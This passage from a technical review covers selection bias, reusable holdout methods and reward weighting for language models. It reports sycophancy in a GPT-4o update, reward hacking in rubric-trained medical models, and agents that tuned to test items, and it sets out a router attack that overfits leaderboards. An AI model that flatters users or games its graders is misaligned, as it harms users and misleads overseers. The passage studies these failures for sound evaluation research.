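Fregonara and colleagues drew their hyperparameters at random, whereas developers often look at the scores before deciding what to try next. Hu and Tang studied a search guided by scores in this way, though for prompts instead of reward weights. A small language model repeatedly rewrote its own instructions and kept a new version if it scored better on a fixed set of questions. After 20 rounds with 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 separate questions. With 256 questions, the gap was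 1 to 5 points. The search tried up to 80 rewrites, far more candidates than most teams could train, so the figures are more useful as a warning about small selection sets than as an estimate for reward weights.

For language models on ordinary benchmarks, the bias seems to be moderate. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated it for the leaders of 14 public benchmarks by repeatedly drawing random samples of the tasks, ranking the models on each sample, and measuring how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full benchmark. After scaling to the full number of tasks, the estimated inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, with the largest value on a benchmark of only 50 tasks.

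On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, they estimated that the top score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high. That is small compared with the score, but it is larger than seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, measured the effect of prompt search with eleven open models on mathematics and law questions. The best prompt scored on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and the search method. This gap overstates the selection bias, because the reference value gives nearly equal weight to all the shortlisted prompts, including truly worse ones. A fairer comparison is to pick the best prompt on half of the questions and score it on the other half. This lowered the average score by 0.7 to 0.9 points, although part of that drop may come from choosing with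 less data.

All these estimates concern luck with the test questions. Reinforcement learning adds luck in training, since two runs with identical reward weights but different random seeds produce different models. A lucky run is a real advantage if the team releases the winning model and reports its performance. But if the team recommends the winning weights to others, the luck won't carry over to their runs, so it inflates the result just as lucky test questions do. A larger benchmark does not reduce this part of the bias.

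Estimates of the variation between training runs differ widely:

- *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports standard deviations of about 0.2 to 1.0 points for models trained to write code.
- *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) reports mostly 1 to 3 points across five subjects, with a maximum of 6.9.
- *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports about 5 points, and calculates that establishing a 2-point gain would then take about 99 seeds.
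- *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that in a fine-tuning experiment, training runs contributed roughly twice as much variation as the choice of test questions.

If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, picking the best of five equally good settings adds about 2.3 points to the reported score on average, even if the benchmark has unlimited questions. If the standard deviation is 0.5 points, it adds about 0.6.

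Chen and colleagues' results from five settings are good evidence that training improved precision. Their main model's precision was 23 points higher than the untrained model's, far more than selection among five settings could plausibly produce. Its helpfulness win rate was 4.4 points above 50%, but luck could account for about half of that lead if runs vary by 2 points. The results are least useful for choosing between λ = 0 and λ = 0.01 (with μ at 0.1), because those settings differ by 1.0 point in precision and 2.6 points in win rate, while two runs with identical weights would typically differ by 2 to 3 points.

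## Reusing a test set when there are several criteria

The selection bias calculations so far assumed that a team fixes all its settings before seeing any scores. Statisticians call it adaptive reuse of the data when earlier scores guide later settings, as in Hu and Tang's prompt search. Adaptive reuse can inflate scores far more than picking the best from a fixed list, and the danger grows when a benchmark reports several criteria.

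### Why the usual error bounds fail

If a team fixes k models in advance and tests them all on the same n questions, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the error:

probability that any score is off by more than ε ≤ 2k × e^(−2ε²n)

About 1,340 questions are enough to measure the scores of 20 models to within 5 points of their true values, all with 95% confidence, and about 2,260 are enough for 2,000 models. A hundred times as many models need only about 70% more questions, because the number of questions required grows with the logarithm of the number of models.

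The inequality applies only if the choice of models does not depend on the test questions. In *The reusable holdout* (2015), Hardt explains that a team breaks this condition as soon as it changes a model because of an earlier score on the same data. This happens even if the questions stay secret, because the scores carry information about them.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed on random data how reusing a holdout set can inflate scores. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, and used half for training and half as a holdout set. They kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, then predicted each label by a vote of the 500 strongest. This classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set, although its true accuracy was 50%. Picking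 the highest-scoring of 10,000 random classifiers on the holdout set would have inflated the score by only about 2 points. The vote inflated it by over 13 points because it combined chance correlations from hundreds of attributes.

Their remedy, the reusable holdout, puts a program called Thresholdout between the analyst and the holdout data. When the analyst asks for a model's score, the program does the following:

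1. It compares the model's score on the training set with its score on the holdout set.
2. If the difference is below a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the training score. The analyst then learns only that the two scores roughly agree.
3. Otherwise, it returns the holdout score with some random noise added and subtracts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

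With a threshold of 4 points, this method prevented the overfitting in the random-label experiment. The formal guarantee does not cover that result, because the experiment used a lower threshold and less noise than the proof requires. The budget can grow roughly with the square of the number of holdout examples.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a simpler rule for competitions in which a public leaderboard shows each team's best result. They measure results as a loss, such as the share of wrong answers, so lower is better. The organizer chooses a step size η and treats each new model as follows:

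1. Calculate the model's loss on the hidden test set.
2. If it is lower than the best published loss by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and publish it as the new best.
3. Otherwise, publish the old best again.

Suppose the step is 1 percentage point and the first model has a loss of 30.2%, so the leaderboard shows 30%. A second model with a loss of 29.6% doesn't change that figure, so its developers can't tell whether it was slightly better or slightly worse than the first. A third model with a loss of 28.4% lowers the figure to 28%.

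Each update lowers the published loss by at least one step, so a 1-point step allows only about 100 updates, however many models a team submits. This limits how many different feedback histories a team could see, and therefore how many models it could build in response. Blum and Hardt apply Hoeffding's inequality to all these possible models at once, and the number of test examples they need grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions.

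The guarantee is loose for test sets of realistic size. With 1,000 submissions and a 5-point step, their counting argument needs about 50,000 examples to keep the published loss within 10 points of the true loss with 95% confidence. For practical use, they suggest a step of one standard error of the difference between the new model and the best one so far. If two settings get different results on 42 of 500 prompts, that step is about 1.3 points.

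They tested this version against an attacker who submits many random sets of answers, keeps those that score better than chance, and then submits their majority vote. If the leaderboard publishes every score precisely, the vote's apparent advantage grows with the square root of the number of submissions, although it does no better than chance on other questions. The Ladder reveals only new records, which soon become rare among random submissions, and its published losses stayed close to the true losses.

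Blum and Hardt point out that researchers who react only to clear improvements over the previous best are in effect following the Ladder algorithm. This habit could help explain why the older studies of image benchmarks and Kaggle competitions found so little overfitting.

### When several models can be best

Allouah and Duchi (2026) ask in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* whether this protection still holds when a benchmark has several criteria. In their version of a leaderboard, a developer submits a model, a user chooses scoring weights, and the evaluator reports the best loss so far under those weights. A model may set a record under some weights but not others.

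In the paper, a model's profile lists its loss on every criterion. The example has three profiles. Suppose the first loss is the share of unsupported claims and the second is the share of missing facts.

| Profile | Loss with equal weights | Loss if only the second criterion counts |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.9) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.1 |

With equal weights, the second profile beats the first by 0.1. If only missing facts count, the third profile beats both earlier ones by at least 0.3. Each new profile therefore clearly beats the earlier ones under some weighting, but the third would not change a leaderboard that always used equal weights.

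Frontier capacity is the length of the longest sequence of this kind. For a margin γ, each new profile b_t must have some allowed weighting w_t under which it beats every earlier profile b_s by at least γ:

w_t · b_s − w_t · b_t ≥ γ for every s < t

The dot stands for a weighted sum of the losses. The three profiles in the example form such a sequence for a margin of 0.1.

If users can look at only one criterion at a time, the capacity for d criteria is 1 + d × ⌊1/γ⌋, where γ is the margin and ⌊1/γ⌋ is 1/γ rounded down. With five criteria and a margin of 0.1, the capacity is 51. It can grow exponentially with d if users can mix the criteria in any proportions. For a simulation with 36 criteria, Allouah and Duchi constructed a sequence of 4,096 profiles.

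### How large the test set must be

Their main theorem concerns n*, the smallest test set with which some method can accurately report the best loss under any requested weights throughout k adaptive submissions. For a fixed error and confidence level,

- n* grows like log k if the number of criteria d is fixed;
- n* grows like √k if d ≥ C log k, where C is a constant.

Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions doubles log k but multiplies √k by ten. Between the two cases, the number of test questions needed for adaptive reuse rises roughly exponentially with the number of criteria until it reaches √k, the number needed to answer arbitrary adaptive queries about the data. With enough criteria, reporting only the best result therefore no longer reduces that number.

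The proof adds to each profile a small term that depends on some property of the test data. Because every new profile wins under its own weights, the published loss reveals one such property in every round. This works even if all the weights are fixed in advance, and a variant works even if the leaderboard gives only an approximate winner and no score. The result also applies to benchmarks that publish every criterion's score or the Pareto front (the models that no other submitted model dominates), since anyone can calculate weighted scores from these.

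The theorem describes the worst case and gives no practical value for C, so a team can't use it to decide whether five criteria are too many. It does suggest a precaution, which is to commit to one set of scoring weights and ignore the separate scores when deciding what to try next. The problem then reduces to an ordinary leaderboard, however many criteria go into the score.

For leaderboards that do need several weightings, Allouah and Duchi extend Blum and Hardt's rule. Their Frontier Ladder keeps a set of released profiles and handles each submission in four steps:

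1. Calculate the new model's profile on the hidden test set.
2. Find the allowed weighting under which it improves most on the released profiles.
3. If a noisy comparison puts this improvement above a margin, add the profile to the set, with random noise on each loss. Otherwise, leave the set unchanged.
4. Report the best loss in the set under the weights the user requested.

Checking only the requested weights would miss profiles that win under weights requested later. Suppose the set contains (0, 1), and (1, 0) arrives while a user is asking about the first criterion alone. The new profile looks useless, but it would win by the largest possible margin if the next user asked about the second criterion alone.

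Frontier capacity limits how many profiles the method can add, and the noise limits how much each one reveals about the test set. Allouah and Duchi leave open whether a simpler method that uses fewer resources could protect test sets of realistic size.

### Attacks on four benchmarks

They also attacked archived results from four language-model benchmarks: HELM Capabilities and HELM Lite, two suites from the same project; LiveBench, which regularly replaces its questions; and Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. The attack used prompt routers, which are rules that send each question to one of two existing models. It had four steps:

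1. Choose two models with complementary strengths, using a separate set of calibration questions.
2. Generate thousands of routers that assign questions to the two models at random, and submit them.
3. Keep routers that look good in the leaderboard's feedback.
4. Build a final router that follows the majority vote of the kept routers on each question.

The archive already contained both models' results on every question, so the attack did not require running a model.

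Allouah and Duchi compared two kinds of feedback. Scalar feedback revealed a router's average loss only if it was lower than that of every earlier submission. Pareto feedback revealed the router's loss on every criterion, but only if no earlier submission dominated it. They split the remaining questions at random into a reused set and a held-out set and repeated the experiment 250 times.

The score gap in the table is the largest difference at any point in a trial between the best published average on the reused set and the best average on the held-out set. The figures are 90th percentiles over the trials. A false winner is a final router that ranks first against the original models on the reused set but not on the held-out set.

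| Benchmark | Criteria | Score gap, Pareto | Score gap, scalar | False winners, Pareto | False winners, scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 6.36 points | 3.86 points | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 10.54 points | 7.22 points | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 4.62 points | 2.00 points | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 11.93 points | 3.48 points | 100% | 61.2% |
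| Average | | 8.36 points | 4.14 points | 95.2% | 48.5% |

No final router ranked first on the held-out questions in any trial, so every apparent victory was false.

On HELM Capabilities, Pareto feedback revealed the profiles of about 1,018 random routers per trial, while scalar feedback revealed about two records. On HELM Lite, scalar feedback revealed almost nothing about the random routers, yet the score gap was still 2.00 points, so that much of the gap probably comes from chance differences between the two sets of questions.

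Requiring a clear improvement reduced false winners, but less with Pareto feedback than with scalar feedback. When a router had to beat every earlier submission by more than 0.5 points under some weighting, false winners on HELM Capabilities fell from 93.2% to 66.8%. With scalar feedback and the same margin, they fell from 56.0% to 8.4%. Larger margins reduced false winners further but could also hide real improvements.

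These were deliberate attacks with 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the others. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary model development runs into the problem. A team that compares five reward weightings isn't trying to exploit luck and has far fewer chances to do so.

Even so, Pareto feedback would show such a team the profiles of all five of Chen and colleagues' settings, whatever order the team tested them in, because none of the settings dominates another on precision, supported claims and win rate.

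### Searches run by AI agents

The number of settings may grow as AI agents take over the search. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours on one GPU to train a small model for one target benchmark. The rules prohibited training on the test questions but let agents check their model's score on the benchmark while they worked. Most agents wrote several versions of their training script, some as many as ten. A run cost at most about $30 in GPU time, so a hundred runs would cost up to about $3,000, plus the fees for the agent.

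One agent tested its model on 150 problems from HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and the model solved 28.7% of them. The agent then trained again on more data and reached 37.3%. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the final evaluation had to reuse most of the problems that had guided the agent's choices.

The best agent averaged 23.2% in the March version of *PostTrainBench* and 27.9% in the later conference version, compared with 51.1% for the official instruction-tuned models. Newer agents have since outscored them. The tested agents mostly trained on example answers and pursued one score at a time, so the results do not show how an automated search over reward weights would behave.

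Agents can also use much more detailed feedback than a list of criterion scores. Claude Opus 4.6 examined individual failures on BFCL, a tool-calling benchmark, and generated training data to target them. Rank and colleagues counted this as contamination, even though the agent had not copied the test questions directly.

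## When the benchmark itself measures the wrong thing

Selection bias and adaptive reuse arise because a test set has a limited number of questions, so more or fresh questions reduce them. A systematic mismatch is a gap between what the suite measures and what the developer wants, and more test data does not shrink it. The two kinds of error add up:

published score − wanted quality = (published score − suite's true score) + (suite's true score − wanted quality)

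The gap between the published score and the suite's true score comes from chance and shrinks toward zero as the team adds questions. Adding questions does not change the gap between the true score and the quality the team wants, and neither does switching to a held-out set drawn and graded like the original.

A mismatch usually has one of three sources:

- The suite leaves out an objective, which gives it a scoring weight of zero.
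- The grader errs in a consistent direction, for example by favoring long answers.
- The test prompts differ from those that people really send.

### An objective with a scoring weight of zero

Suppose a team tests the Bellevue assistant on precision and coverage and averages the two. The team also wants the assistant to admit when it doesn't know something, but the suite does not test this. Raising the reward weight on coverage has these effects (the numbers are invented):

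| | Lower coverage weight | Higher coverage weight |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 70% | 69% |
| Coverage | 50% | 57% |
| Suite average | 60% | 63% |
| Admits not knowing (unmeasured) | 80% | 50% |

The higher weight scores 3 points higher on the suite, and a suite a hundred times larger would only make that lead more certain. The lower weight would score higher overall if admitting ignorance counted for more than about 9% of the overall score.

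OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with short answers. The older model o4-mini answered 24% correctly, and its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly. A suite that counted only correct answers would rank the older model slightly higher. But o4-mini answered 75% of the questions incorrectly, while its successor answered 26% incorrectly and declined to answer about half.

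### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it clearly more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user ratings sometimes favor agreeable answers.

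A new reward can weaken an old one even if nobody lowers the old one's weight. If the primary reward has a weight of 0.8 out of a total of 1, adding another reward with a weight of 0.25 reduces its share to 64%. (These numbers are only an illustration, since OpenAI did not publish its weights.)

The update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, and in A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried it. No evaluation used in the release decision tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users seemed to like it. OpenAI began rolling it back on April 28 and later called the release the wrong decision.

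The A/B tests were also weak because their measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data as the new reward. A model that had learned to get approval by agreeing with users would do well on both the reward and those ratings. Testing with more users would have measured approval more precisely without revealing the problem.

OpenAI calls its explanation of the cause an early assessment and published no experiment that removed one change at a time. Its account is therefore better evidence that the evaluations had a gap than that the new reward caused the behavior.

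OpenAI scored GPT-5's answers for sycophancy on conversations resembling real use and used the scores as a reward in training. On its offline test, sycophancy fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for gpt-5-main. Because training targeted a similar score, some improvement on this test was likely. Early measurements on live traffic, which are stronger evidence, showed sycophancy falling by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

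### Graders that err in one direction

A grader can be wrong without affecting which setting wins. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a grader that adds the same constant to every true score, which leaves the ranking unchanged. In *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed financial models, one judge tended to be stricter than a human grader and another tended to be more lenient. Switching to the more lenient judge raised scores by 4 to 15 points, but every significant difference between the calibration methods kept its direction.

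A benchmark's errors can distort the choice of reward weights when they depend on something the weights change. For example, a grader that overrates long answers will also overrate any weights that produce them.

Developers can look for such errors by comparing a grader's verdicts with people's. For *Legal Research Bench* (2026), three attorneys and three candidate judge models scored the same 341 rubric items. The individual attorneys agreed with their majority verdict 83.4% of the time, and all three models did at least as well. The team chose GPT-5.4 partly because its errors were fairly balanced. It wrongly passed 5.6% of items and wrongly failed 7.0%.

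Such a check can mislead if a developer also uses the human labels to tune the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a model that rated code quality from 1 to 5. With instructions tuned on 15 code directories, the judge exactly matched the human ratings for 80% of them, but for only 51.9% of the full suite of 54. If the 54 include the original 15, agreement on the other 39 was about 41%.

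Some of the drop may come from the labels, because senior engineers rated only the 15 directories and a model calibrated to their ratings labeled the other 39. But the sample of 15 is also very small. At a true agreement rate of 52%, the standard error is 13 points, so trying several versions of the instructions could easily inflate the result through selection bias. Once the team adopts the judge, it will make the same kinds of error on every model it grades.

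Four rounds of changes to the rubric never raised agreement on the full suite above its initial 46.3%. Agreement reached 51.9% only when Wahi made the judge write its reasons before its score.

### The same judges with and without a rubric

Even an accurate grader can favor worse answers if its rubric omits something important. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions, with GPT-OSS-120B grading the answers against rubrics. Three stronger models then compared the trained model's answers with the untrained model's. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't.

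The judges without rubrics also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics came from RubricHub, whose criteria mostly require an answer to include something, as Ryu and colleagues also found. After training, the model met 42.5% of those criteria, up from 27.6%, but its success rate on criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers became almost three times as long.

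A weaker grader made the problem worse. Mahmoud and colleagues tracked the criteria that the training grader newly credited as met during training. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the share of these that all three stronger judges rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%, and overall quality fell less than half as much. A better grader removed much of the problem, but it could not penalize faults that the rubrics did not mention.

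The judges without rubrics also applied scoring weights of their own, because they were told to rate conciseness and relevance and to pay special attention to factual correctness. These judges were models too, and the team trained each configuration only once. The reversal shows how much the verdict depends on the criteria, but not how often patients or doctors would prefer the untrained model.

### How well reward-model benchmarks predict training

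The HelpSteer2 team chose reward weights by how well they separated good answers from bad ones on RewardBench prompts. This makes sense only if doing well on that benchmark produces better models after training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that among the best reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after training.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) takes about 70% of its prompts from people's unpublished conversations with chatbots. Reward models that led the first RewardBench scored 20 or more points lower on this one. The drop is weak evidence of overfitting, because the format also became harder. Models had to pick the better of two answers in the first version, but must find the one good answer among four in most of the second. A model that is right about any pair 90% of the time would pick the good answer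 over three bad ones only 73% of the time, if the three comparisons were independent.

Scores on the two versions of the benchmark agreed less closely for outside models than for models the team had trained itself. Malik and colleagues take this as a sign that some outside developers may have tuned their models to the first version.

How well the new benchmark predicts results depends on how developers use the reward model. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. Across 113 reward models, the correlation between the benchmark score and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.87. For reinforcement learning, the team tested 17 reward models and found that the benchmark mainly identified the poor ones. Reward models scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 produced similarly good language models, and some top scorers did badly because they came from a different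 model family than the language model being trained.

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model separately with two judge models, which scored 87.9 and 88.5 on RewardBench 2. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on outside tests the model trained with the lower-scoring judge kept improving while the other collapsed. The higher-scoring judge reached 36.7% of its correct verdicts for the wrong reason, compared with 20.1% for the other judge. The paper illustrates this problem with a judge that correctly prefers a comforting reply to a cold one, but does so because the reply has bullet points. A policy trained by such a judge could learn to write bullet points rather than to comfort the user. Wrong reasons may explain the collapse, but this is not proven, because the comparison covers only one pair of judges and another model assessed their reasons.

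Another weakness of overall agreement is that a judge can score well on it by telling easy prompts from hard ones. GRPO needs a judge that can distinguish between answers to the same prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested five judges, and all of them tracked quality less well within a prompt than across prompts.

### Prompts unlike real use

A suite can cover every objective and use a good grader but still favor the wrong weights if its prompts are unrepresentative. The reversal between familiar and unfamiliar tasks in *From Refuse to Richness* is one example. Unrepresentative prompts also cause problems for reward models. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used reward models on prompts from a different collection than their training data. With a method that corrected only for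 answer length, quality fell during reinforcement learning, as measured by a larger reward model. Training on both overall preferences and separate ratings for qualities such as correctness and verbosity worked better.

Test prompts may differ from real use for good reasons. If a harmful behavior occurs in one conversation in 10,000, a random sample of 500 will miss it 95% of the time. In its system card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI describes testing offline on difficult, near-worst-case conversations and using live measurements to find out how common a problem is.

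A developer can also estimate violation rates in real use before release. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on a sample resembling real traffic, with identifying details removed. In the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI reports that such estimates had correctly predicted whether violation rates would increase very significantly. The estimates are therefore useful for catching large failures, but this result is little evidence that they can detect the small differences that often separate two reward weightings.

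### When more training makes the answers worse

Reward over-optimization means training so hard on an imperfect reward that true quality stops improving or falls. The classic experiment is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings are expensive, they let a large reward model, called the gold model, stand in for people. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences and then optimized language models against the proxies. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. With d as the square root of the drift from the starting model, the gold score followed

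- d × (α − β × d) for best-of-n sampling;
- d × (α − β × log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α describes the early gain and β the damage from further optimization. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α / (2β). Larger proxies and more preference data generally gave better gold scores.

Random error alone would not normally produce the fall. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, then

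expected true gain = proxy gain × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

When true quality and the proxy's error have equal variances, half of any gain in the proxy score is, on average, a real gain in quality. As with selection bias, choosing a higher score still brings higher quality on average. Quality falls only if the proxy's errors take a different form, such as scores that are consistently too high for the kind of answer that optimization produces.

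Later work found that the curve takes different shapes. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal model's proxy reward for surface features such as citations and legal jargon climbed from −0.5 to +1.7, while its true reward stayed near zero. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimization even in methods that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model. Correcting for length did not prevent it.

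More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly like

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the allowed drift. Once data is the limit, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 22%. Collecting new feedback and retraining the reward model also slows over-optimization, but according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), each round brings a smaller benefit.

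The best reward weights may therefore depend on how long the model is trained. In the medical experiment with the weak grader, the HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277 by step 450, although the training grader's scores showed no peak. A weight for this reward could look good in a short trial but be too high for the full run.

### Every suite omits something

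One could object that no suite can measure everything people value, so any result can be criticized for leaving something out. Adding tests also creates problems, because each new objective needs a scoring weight and a benchmark with more criteria is easier to overfit through repeated use.

A benchmark's failure to measure some quality does not alone discredit a result. Many such omissions are harmless, because the unmeasured quality does not change with the reward weights or improves along with the measured ones. An omission matters if the weights under comparison could plausibly damage the unmeasured quality. A team that raises the weight on coverage has good reason to check for padding and invented facts, but much less reason to check arithmetic. It can run such checks on only the last few candidates, so that the results do not guide the whole search.

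By this standard, OpenAI could have caught the sycophancy problem. It had discussed the risk for some time, its published guidelines discouraged the behavior, and a reward based on users' approval made it more likely. Developers can also check a grader against human labels not used to tune it, and compare test prompts with a sample of real requests.

Some known omissions are harder to check. Emotional dependence on a chatbot may develop over many conversations, and OpenAI says it is difficult to measure, partly because it is important but appears to be rare. Other faults can't be tested for because nobody has thought of them yet. People who read answers without a checklist may notice such faults, as some of OpenAI's testers began to do, but this helps only if their doubts can delay a release when the scores look good.

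## Pareto fronts: keeping several trade-offs instead of one

A search for the best reward weights usually keeps one setting and discards the rest, although a discarded setting may suit other users better. A team can instead keep every setting that isn't plainly worse than another and choose among them later.

### Dominance and the front

One setting dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front consists of the settings that no other available setting dominates. Suppose a team has trained four versions of the Bellevue assistant, with these invented scores:

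| Version | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 90% | 30% |
| Balanced | 55% | 55% |
| Full | 30% | 90% |
| Weak | 50% | 50% |

Balanced dominates Weak. The other three versions form the front.

A setting that maximizes a weighted sum with positive weights is on the front. Suppose setting x has the highest sum but setting y dominates it. Then y scores at least as high as x on every objective and higher on at least one. Because the weights are positive, y has the higher sum, which contradicts the assumption. The argument fails if a weight is zero, because y may beat x only on the objective with that weight.

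The converse is false, since a setting can be on the front and still lose under every weighting. If w is the weight on precision, Cautious scores 30 + 60w, Full scores 90 − 60w, and Balanced always scores 55. Balanced never wins because Cautious and Full tie at 60 when w is 0.5, and at any other weight one of them scores more than 60.

The same thing happens in real data. None of the five settings that Chen and colleagues trained dominates another, but linear scoring weights can select only three of them. Suppose a provider sends 40% of requests to the model trained for precision and detail, and 60% to the model trained for precision and helpfulness:

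| | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01, μ = 0) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and helpfulness (λ = 0, μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| 40/60 mix of these two | 70.7% | 32.7 | 47.4% |
| Precision only (λ = 0, μ = 0) | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |

The mix beats the precision-only model on every measure, so it has a higher weighted score under any weights. The mix's score is an average of its two parts' scores, so at least one part must score at least as high as the mix. That part also beats the precision-only model, so the precision-only model can't come first.

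The setting with λ = 0.01 and μ = 0.1, which Chen and colleagues call equally reasonable, has the same problem. It reached 67.1% precision, 32.8 supported claims and a 51.8% win rate. A 73/27 mix of the main model and the setting with λ = 0.1 and μ = 0.1 would do better on all three, with 67.8%, 33.1 and 52.1%. No weighted sum of these averages can therefore justify choosing the λ = 0.01 setting, but another rule could, such as getting as much detail as possible while keeping the win rate above 50%.

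The published table has no error bars. The second mix wins by less than one unit on each measure, so another training run could easily reverse that result. The first mix wins by larger margins (1.0 point of precision, 2.7 claims and 3.9 points of win rate), so its result is somewhat safer.

### Do weighted sums miss part of the front?

Many papers say that fixed linear weights cannot reach the dented parts of a front, where Balanced lies in the example. Lu and colleagues give this as a reason for changing the weights during training, and *One Model for All* (2026) and *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) repeat it.

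The claim holds if every policy must be deterministic, meaning that it always makes the same choice in the same situation. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) gives an example in which the policy has to pick a single option, and weighted sums miss some undominated options. But the claim fails for average rewards once policies may be random. Take any two policies and toss a biased coin for each prompt to decide which one answers. If the coin picks the first policy with probability p, then

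average reward of the mix = p × average of the first + (1 − p) × average of the second

This holds for every objective, so the attainable averages include the straight line between any two attainable points. A set with this property is convex, and its front never bends inward. For example, an even mix of Cautious and Full averages 60% on both objectives and dominates Balanced.

Every point on the front of a convex set lies on a straight line (a plane, with three objectives) that has the whole set on one side. The line's slope gives weights for which the point is optimal. At the ends of the front, some of these weights may be zero.

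*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) concluded, long before the current work on language models, that policies optimal for linear weights are enough if random policies are allowed, because mixing them produces the rest of the front. Lu and colleagues cite the survey to support the claim that linear weights are not enough, but in the survey this is true only for deterministic policies. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) adds that, in the decision problems it studies, a mix of at most K deterministic policies is enough for any trade-off among K objectives.

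Language models already sample their words at random, and a provider can also divide requests between two models. The shape of the front is therefore not the main obstacle, but practical limits remain.

A mix is balanced only on average. With the 40/60 mix above, 40% of users would get answers from the model that pads its answers with loosely related facts. To make every answer balanced, a developer has to reward balance within each answer, for example with F1.

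Training may also fail to find the best policy for its weights. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, adding a reward for detail raised precision above the level reached by rewarding precision alone, which could hardly have happened if the precision-only training had fully maximized precision. However, the drift penalty and the change of graders could explain part of the increase. More generally, Lu and Jiang point out that guarantees based on convexity do not transfer cleanly to language-model training. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) traces a known failure of weighted sums in supervised learning to disagreement between the gradients of tasks that share one model.

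### Sweeping the weights

The most direct way to draw a front is to train one model for each of many weightings. With weights in steps of 0.1, this takes 11 models for two objectives, 66 for three and 1,001 for five.

Evenly spaced weights can still leave large gaps. Suppose a model can give only the two Bellevue answers from earlier, A (95% precision, 30% coverage) and B (70% on both), and the reference model gives each half the time. Without a drift penalty, the best policy switches abruptly from B to A at the precision weight where they tie, about 0.615. With the penalty,

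probability of A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R_A − R_B) / β))

where R_A and R_B are the weighted sums for the two answers and β is the strength of the penalty. For β = 0.05, the results are:

| Weight on precision | Probability of A | Average precision | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 0.25 | 0.9% | 70.2% | 69.7% |
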